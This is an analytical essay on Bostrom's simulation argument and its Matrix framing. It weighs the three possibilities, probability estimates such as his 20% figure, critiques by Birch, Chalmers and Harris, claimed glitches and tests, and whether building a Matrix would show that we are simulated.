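The essay barely mentions any of this. The formula shows that even very rare builders can be enough to put most people in simulations. But the essay only explains why Architects might lose interest, so readers could easily think that a good reason to abstain is enough to make the second possibility true.

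Civilizations can abstain for different reasons, which makes it easier for almost all of them to abstain. Suppose that conscience, boredom and fear each stop 99 in 100 mature civilizations, independently of one another, so that one in a million still runs simulations. If one civilization in ten matures and each of those that run simulations creates a million simulated histories, only about 9% of people are simulated. If each creates a billion, about 99% are.

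Greene answers that lone dissenters pose the same problem for any technology that lets one person destroy a civilization, such as nuclear weapons or self-replicating nanobots. If civilizations can't control such technology, they die out and the first possibility is true. If they survive, they have learned to stop individuals from using dangerous technology.

The comparison with nanobots fails for basement civilizations. A civilization that can't control its nanobots dies, so only those that can control them survive. But failing to control its Matrix-builders doesn't harm a basement civilization, because it isn't in a simulation that someone could shut down. Careless basement civilizations therefore aren't eliminated, and they could go on to fill their computers with people like us.

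Architects could also deal with stacking by limiting their simulated civilizations' computing power, as Bostrom suggests in the FAQ, which need not kill the people inside. An Architect who can do this has little reason to fear that her simulated people will overload the computer. She might still fear that whoever runs her own world, if it is simulated, will shut it down, but she would not be harmed by a limit that only kept her Matrices from working. Greene's worry that tampering spoils the results applies much less to art or tourism than to research.

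Such limits would stop only simulated civilizations from building simulations, so unsimulated ones would still need other reasons to abstain. It would be good for us if they did abstain. Bostrom told Hanson in March 2001 that simulators would probably often terminate simulations that came to need a lot of computing power, which happens when the inhabitants become posthuman. He concluded that the best we can hope for is the second possibility, that almost all civilizations able to build such simulations choose not to.

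### How to live in a Matrix

Bostrom says the idea that we live in a Matrix might have major practical consequences if we knew the Architects' motives, but we know almost nothing about them. This is consistent with his earlier speculation, because the simulation argument can allow for Architects with any of a dozen motives, while practical advice would require knowing which one ours had. Without that knowledge, he says, we should run experiments, look for regularities and use common sense, as we would anyway. In the FAQ he recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals.

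Bostrom makes some tentative exceptions. The physical world can't suddenly stop existing, but a simulated one can if the Architect shuts it down. An afterlife would also be possible, since the Architect could revive the dead in another simulation or bring them into his own world. The Architect might also reward or punish people on moral grounds, which would give everyone a selfish reason to behave well. Bostrom adds in his newspaper article that if the simulator were a faithful descendant of a present-day Christian fundamentalist, the moral standards might be Christian.

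The Architect could also conceivably simulate some people too crudely to have experiences, although they behave much like everyone else. Bostrom notes that philosophers disagree about whether such people are possible in principle. The 2003 paper adds a reason not to suspect that your neighbors are like this, which is that simulations of a single mind would have to be about 100 billion times as common as ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in them.

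Hanson drew much bolder conclusions in 2001. He argued that you should weigh all the worlds you might be living in, and guess what simulations are like from the ones people make today. He concluded that you should live more for today, because many of these simulations stop early, and care less about distant people, because they may be fakes. He also thought you should be entertaining and keep the famous people around you happy, because simulators may enjoy drama and like to play celebrities.

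Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, counted 21 "if"s in the piece. In a message that Hanson quotes, he objected that such speculation depends too much on what the simulators want. Bostrom writes in the FAQ that Hanson's points may be sound as far as they go, but that they are weak and other considerations partly outweigh them. Hanson is right that even a small chance of living in a simulation should influence what you do somewhat, but it is hard to know in which direction. His advice to live a praiseworthy life, in case the simulators judge people morally, is hard to combine with his advice to care less about others.

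Greene warns against experiments to find out whether we are simulated. He compares them to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If we find nothing, we learn very little, and if we find that we are simulated, we may become useless to the researchers, who might then shut us down. Bostrom agrees that a decisive experiment would probably be unwise, but thinks one would be hard to design because simulators could fake the results. He says philosophical arguments are safe because unsimulated people would make the same arguments and reach the same conclusions.

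### Stacked Matrices and the virtuous circle

At the end of *Reloaded*, Neo stops some machines with his mind while outside the Matrix, which made viewers wonder whether the supposedly real world was another Matrix. *Revolutions* showed that it wasn't, but Bostrom says it could have been. An Architect has strong reason to think that she might be in a Matrix too. If she lives in unsimulated reality but believes she is simulated, she is wrong only through bad luck, since her reasoning is as good as anyone's.

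Everyone, including the people in the basement, may therefore have a selfish reason to behave morally, in case someone below is judging them. If behaving morally includes treating the people you simulate as they deserve, Architects who act on this reason will reward virtue in their own Matrices. That strengthens everyone's reason to be good, which leads more Architects to reward virtue, and so on. Bostrom calls this a "virtuous circle" but admits it is rather tenuous, because it depends on the chance that we are simulated and on speculation about the Architects' motives.

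The reasoning also doesn't favor morality over other standards. If Architects rewarded people for being entertaining, as Hanson suggests they might, similar circular reasoning could make everyone more theatrical. Moral Architects might also refuse to build worlds with as much suffering as ours. If so, the more seriously Architects took morality, the fewer such worlds they would build, and the less reason anyone in a world like ours would have to expect a judge.

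## How likely each possibility is, and what would count as evidence

An Architect's motives matter to us only if there is a fair chance that we have one. In the essay, Bostrom puts that chance at about 20%, far more than most people would give to older philosophical stories in which the world we see is an illusion.

### Brains in vats

Bostrom points out that traditional skeptical arguments give nobody a positive reason to believe their scenarios. Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him about the whole external world, and modern philosophers imagine a mad scientist who keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it the signals a brain in a head would receive. The skeptic asks how you know you aren't that brain. At best, the question shows that you can't rule the story out, and you can still think it wildly improbable. Even if a few such brains existed, brains in heads might outnumber them so heavily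 that yours would almost certainly be in a head.

The simulation argument assumes that science is broadly right, including about the computers a mature civilization could build. If those computers could simulate astronomical numbers of people like us, simulated people might outnumber everyone else. You can therefore treat the chance that you live in a Matrix as negligible only if you are nearly certain that something keeps simulated people rare. Dismissing the idea that you are a brain in a vat doesn't require similar certainty, because we have no reason to expect many such brains.

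### Can a simulated person trust physics?

If we are simulated, though, our physics may describe only the simulation. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, turns this worry into a dilemma. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computing to reach the three possibilities. But to conclude that we might well be simulated, he needs our evidence to leave open whether we have flesh-and-blood hands. Since we surely know at least as much about our hands as about planet-sized computers, Birch calls it "selective scepticism" to trust the evidence about computing while doubting that we have hands.

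Bostrom replies in the FAQ that at least one of the three possibilities is true whether or not we are simulated. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computing is sound and the argument holds as before. If we are, the third possibility is true.

The second case wrongly infers that if we are simulated, almost everyone like us is too, a slip Birch noticed in an earlier version of the reply. Our simulators' physics might be so restrictive that they need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person, and they may have done so only a few times. They could still make us believe in powerful computers just by simulating someone having the relevant experiences. They wouldn't have to run a planet-sized computer, because nobody on Earth has built one. The two cases therefore establish only the weaker, four-part claim that one of the three possibilities is true or we are simulated anyway.

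Birch argues that this weaker claim no longer determines how confident you should be. He returns to Bostrom's analogy with a gene that has no noticeable effects. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the gene, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the true figure could be anything, so Birch sees no reason why you should be at least 60% confident that you are one.

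But the added alternative is itself a way of being simulated, so it can't make a simulation less likely. Suppose you give the first two possibilities 70% between them. In the other 30%, either your science is sound and almost everyone like you is simulated, or your science has misled you because you are simulated. If you accept the bland indifference principle, nearly all of that 30% goes to being simulated. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers gives a similar answer and adds that if our evidence about computing is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation.

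Birch could still say that unsimulated people are more likely than simulated people to see apparent evidence of vast computing power, which would be a reason not to apply the indifference principle. That is a fair point, but the evidence would have to be far more likely among unsimulated people to outweigh a large simulated majority. Historians re-creating their own past would also have a reason to reproduce their own physics. The two-case reply therefore justifies taking the simulation hypothesis seriously, although it doesn't prove the three possibilities in the form Bostrom gives them.

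### The case for the first possibility

The essay's case for early extinction rests on the premise that we have no reason to think we are luckier than other civilizations. If most civilizations die out early, this premise gives us a reason to expect that ours will too, but it gives us no reason to think that most do.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests that the most natural explanation for civilizations going extinct before reaching a posthuman stage is some powerful and dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanobots that feed on dirt and organic matter. He also describes evidence that would override the general odds. If we discovered that a giant meteor was about to hit us, we should be more pessimistic about our own survival than about that of civilizations in general.

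Ordinary pessimism isn't enough to make the first possibility true. In *Nick Bostrom*, a 2025 interview on the podcast Young and Profiting, Bostrom says that extinction would have to be close to universal among advanced civilizations throughout the universe. Suppose one mature civilization in a hundred runs simulations, and each of those runs a billion. Then at least half of all people are simulated unless fewer than one civilization in ten million matures. Even if nine civilizations in ten destroyed themselves and the rest matured, the share that matured would be a million times that threshold.

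The 2003 paper also includes a qualification missing from the essay, that a civilization can fail to mature without dying out soon. It might stay at or somewhat above our level for a long time before going extinct, or technological civilization might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. This makes the first possibility somewhat easier to satisfy and less bleak than the essay suggests. But the stagnation or collapse has to be permanent, because the argument has no deadline. A society that recovered and matured after a hundred thousand years would still count as a success.

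### From a third to a fifth

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that, given our present ignorance, it seems sensible to divide our credence "roughly evenly" among the three possibilities, or about a third each. In the essay, he again says that we have no strong evidence for or against any of them and should give them all a significant probability. But he adds that we might put the chance of living in a Matrix below 50%, and that something like 20% would seem "quite reasonable". He doesn't explain why this figure is lower than a third.

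In a 2009 reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, Bostrom denied having argued that we should believe we are simulated, and wrote, "I believe that we are probably not simulated." This is consistent with both earlier figures. By 2025 he had stopped giving a figure. In the FAQ he assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and says he usually avoids a number, partly because it could suggest false precision. In the podcast he was pressed twice for the odds but said only that he took the hypothesis seriously.

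It may seem odd to give 20% to a possibility that the essay first words as our "almost certainly" living in a Matrix. If "almost certainly" described our own credence, then anyone whose credence was 20% would already know that the third possibility was false. The wording makes sense if the third possibility is about how many people are simulated, and "almost certainly" is what we should conclude if it is true. Your overall credence is then an average over the cases. Suppose you give the third possibility 20%, and think that 99.9% of people like you are simulated if it is true and 0.1% if it isn't. Your credence in being simulated is

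0.2 × 0.999 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.2

Other philosophers have treated the essay's figure as Bostrom's considered view, though it was a remark in a book for film-goers. Harris, in the philosophy journal article *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites the essay for a probability "on the order of 20%" and reports that Chalmers suggests roughly 25%. Harris thinks such figures are premature, because the danger of a shutdown makes the second possibility likely. He also mentions Eric Schwitzgebel, who considers a simulation highly improbable but worth allowing for in practical decisions. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doesn't take the idea that we live in a simulation seriously at all.

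### Why 20%, and not 5% or 40%?

If you divide probability evenly among the alternatives, the result depends on how you count them. Bostrom's three alternatives get a third each. If you merge the first two into "something prevents a simulated majority", being simulated gets a half. This happens to match the "about 50–50" in the headline of Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*. If you add being simulated to Chalmers's six sim blockers, it gets one seventh, or about 14%.

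The bland indifference principle can't settle which count is right. Bostrom says in the 2003 paper that the principle covers only which observer you are, and that it doesn't in general tell you to treat rival hypotheses as equally likely when you lack information about them. He therefore needs another reason to split the probability evenly, and ignorance alone is a very weak one.

One could instead estimate the parts separately. The third possibility requires that more than a tiny fraction of civilizations mature, and that more than a tiny fraction of those build Matrices:

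| Enough civilizations mature | If so, enough of them build | Third possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |

Nothing in the essay favors one of these rows over the others. All three results depend on the assumptions that computers can be conscious and that the simulations are feasible. Someone who thought there was only an even chance that computers can be conscious would have to halve all three.

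The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that we are unlikely to be in a simulation because our experiences are rich and coherent. He thinks most programs that could generate a simulated life would produce poorer, more fragmented and more chaotic experiences. If you object that simulators would want to make coherent worlds, he asks why we should assume anything about their aims, or even that they exist, since a computer might form by a random fluctuation of matter. This counts against the general idea that we might be in a simulation, but much less against Bostrom's argument, which is about civilizations that begin much like ours and may have recognizable reasons to simulate people like us.

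So 20% is best read as a rough way of saying "less likely than not, but not negligible". The claim that the probability is not negligible has better support than the number itself. To get your credence down to 1%, you would need to be about 99% sure that almost all civilizations fail to mature, almost all mature ones choose not to run simulations, or one of Bostrom's assumptions is false.

### Glitches and pop-up windows

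In the films, déjà vu happens when the machines change something in the Matrix, and the Oracle, a program that advises Neo, explains ghosts and angels as programs misbehaving. People have written to Bostrom about glitches they think they noticed themselves. One reported seeing flickering pixels in his bathroom mirror, and another reported hearing voices in his head. Bostrom answers that we should expect such reports whether or not we are simulated, because people hallucinate, misremember and make things up. He adds that anyone able to simulate conscious brains could almost certainly also stop them from noticing a fault. In the FAQ he compares this with dreaming, when our brains usually keep us from noticing even fantastic anomalies.

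For the same reason, the absence of glitches is only weak evidence that we are not in a simulation. Harris expects faults to become more common with each level of simulation within a simulation, but the number of simulated worlds may grow even faster, so most worlds without visible faults could still be many levels removed from the original world.

Architects who wanted us to know we were in a Matrix could tell us. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in your visual field with a message that you are living in a Matrix and an invitation to click for more information. By his reasoning about the voices, one person who saw such a window should suspect a hallucination first. If everyone saw it at once and clicking on it worked, that would be hard to explain without a Matrix. But the lack of a window is weak evidence against a Matrix, since many Architects would have reasons to stay hidden.

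Physicists have looked for subtler signs that we are in a simulation. Beane and colleagues proposed that if a simulation divided space into a grid, the highest-energy cosmic rays might arrive unevenly from different directions. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, and notes that physicists already have improved grid techniques that remove the effect. He also rejects press reports that Ringel and Kovrizhin had proved we are not simulated. Their paper concerned quantum systems that ordinary computers can't simulate efficiently, but simulators could use quantum computers or fake the readings on our instruments.

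These answers make the simulation hypothesis hard to test directly, because no measurement can count heavily against it if simulators can fake any measurement. Bostrom accepts that no simple experiment is likely to decide among the three possibilities, but says the same is true of most theoretical science. He thinks the hypothesis is still testable in a weaker sense, because we can find evidence about the other two possibilities.

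Your position in life might also be a small piece of evidence. Bostrom told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people whom simulators would be especially likely to simulate have somewhat more reason to think they are simulated, though he doesn't think it is "a huge effect". He gave Donald Trump and Elon Musk as extreme cases. Felton (2026) reported the remark on 25 June in *Prominent people have more reason to believe we live in a simulation*. The argument depends on simulators running partial simulations, in which only the main characters are conscious. A complete simulation of history would contain one Musk and billions of obscure people, just as the original did, so being famous would be no evidence of living in one.

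### Neo's escape

Bostrom thinks Neo should be much more suspicious than he is. Neo knows that there are many Matrices and that most people he has met spend their whole lives in one. When he wakes in what looks like the real world, he may only have moved to another level of simulation. The Wachowskis can stipulate that the escape is real, but Neo has no way of knowing that. Bostrom concludes that a rational Neo could never be "at all confident" that he had escaped.

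That goes slightly too far. Neo has lost one ordinary reason for trusting the world around him, since his previous world looked just as real. But how confident he should be that he has escaped depends on what share of escape experiences are simulated. If there were nine fake escapes for every real one, he should be 90% sure that his was fake. If Architects rarely staged escapes, he could be fairly confident that his was real. He can infer from the existence of many Matrices that fake escapes are possible, but not how common they are.

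### Getting closer to the technology

Bostrom thinks our partial progress toward building a Matrix already counts as evidence. He said in the 2025 podcast that as we get closer to the technology, it becomes less plausible that nearly every civilization like ours falls short of it. That shifts probability from the first possibility to the other two. Conversely, he says in the FAQ that if we discovered a hazard so hard to avoid that it destroyed practically every advanced civilization, the first possibility would become more likely and the others less likely.

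Evidence against the first possibility may only modestly raise the probability that we live in a Matrix. Suppose you start with 40% for the first possibility, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, treating them as exclusive. If new evidence is half as likely under the first possibility as under the others, you end up with 25%, 50% and 25%. The second possibility gains 10 percentage points, and the third gains 5. To raise the third much further, we would also need evidence that mature civilizations want to build Matrices.

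Progress can also reveal new dangers. Bostrom told Raskin in 2026 that there seem to be big difficulties in aligning AI, or getting it to do what people intend, and called this an "unfortunate vindication" of his warnings. These difficulties make human extinction more likely, but they aren't straightforward evidence for the first possibility, because a machine civilization that outlived us could still mature and build Matrices.

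### If we built one ourselves

Bostrom makes a much stronger claim about actually building a Matrix. If the Wachowskis had created a real Matrix instead of a film about one, he writes, they would rationally have to conclude that they were almost certainly in a Matrix themselves. The first two possibilities both imply that hardly any civilization like ours ever builds one, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours did.

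Suppose the first two possibilities have a combined probability of 80% and imply that one civilization in a million builds a Matrix, while the third has a probability of 20% and implies that one in ten does. If we then build a Matrix ourselves, the probability of the third possibility rises to over 99.99%.

Chalmers objects to a simpler version of this reasoning, in which creating simulated people adds to the simulated majority and so makes it more likely that we belong to it. If you have just created a trillion simulated people, and none of them has the experience of creating anyone, you know that you are not one of them. According to Chalmers, Bostrom thinks that if the trillion were perfect copies of you, each with the experience of creating a trillion more, you should conclude that you are probably a copy. But most simulated people would presumably not be copies of their makers.

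Chalmers fixes the argument by not counting the simulated people we create ourselves. If nothing prevents simulations, most of the remaining people like us are still simulated, and we are probably among them. The essay's claim about the Wachowskis can still hold in this version, because building a Matrix would be evidence about what other civilizations do. The claim would fail if no other civilization existed, because we might then be the original population, with every simulated person our own creation.

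The podcaster Joe Rogan asked Bostrom in 2019 whether we might have come first, before anyone created simulated people. Bostrom replies in the FAQ that if everyone guessed that they came first, almost everyone would be wrong. This is a good answer for people at our stage, who can't tell which generation they belong to, but it is weaker for people who have built a Matrix, because they have learned something that sets them apart from most people like us.

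Harris uses that difference to reverse Bostrom's inference. An attempt to build a Matrix inside a simulation can fail because a deeper computer runs out of power, but an attempt in the basement can't, so success is some evidence that we are not simulated. He first calls success "evidentially equivocal" because it counts against our being in a simulation that prevents its inhabitants from building a Matrix, but not against our being in one that lets them. He then argues that if we are simulated, our simulation probably does prevent us from building one, so success is, on balance, evidence against our being simulated.

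The calculation about the Wachowskis assumed that one civilization in ten goes on to build if the third possibility is true. Since nearly all civilizations like ours would then be simulated, this means that Architects often let simulated civilizations build. Suppose instead that each builder in the basement runs a million simulated histories, and ignore any further levels:

- If one simulated civilization in ten thousand gets to build, there are a hundred simulated builders for every unsimulated one. A builder should be about 99% sure of being simulated.
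- If one in a million gets to build, the chances are even.
- If none does, every builder is unsimulated, even though almost everyone at our present stage is simulated.

Bostrom accepts that most civilizations may be simulated ones that never build a Matrix of their own. That leaves room for the exceptions his claim needs, simulated civilizations that do build one, but the essay's "almost certainly" depends on how common they are. It may also depend on how much we build. Architects who step in only when a simulated civilization uses too much computing power might well allow one small Matrix. If we ran millions of Matrices for centuries and nobody interfered, we would have better grounds for thinking that we were not in a simulation ourselves.
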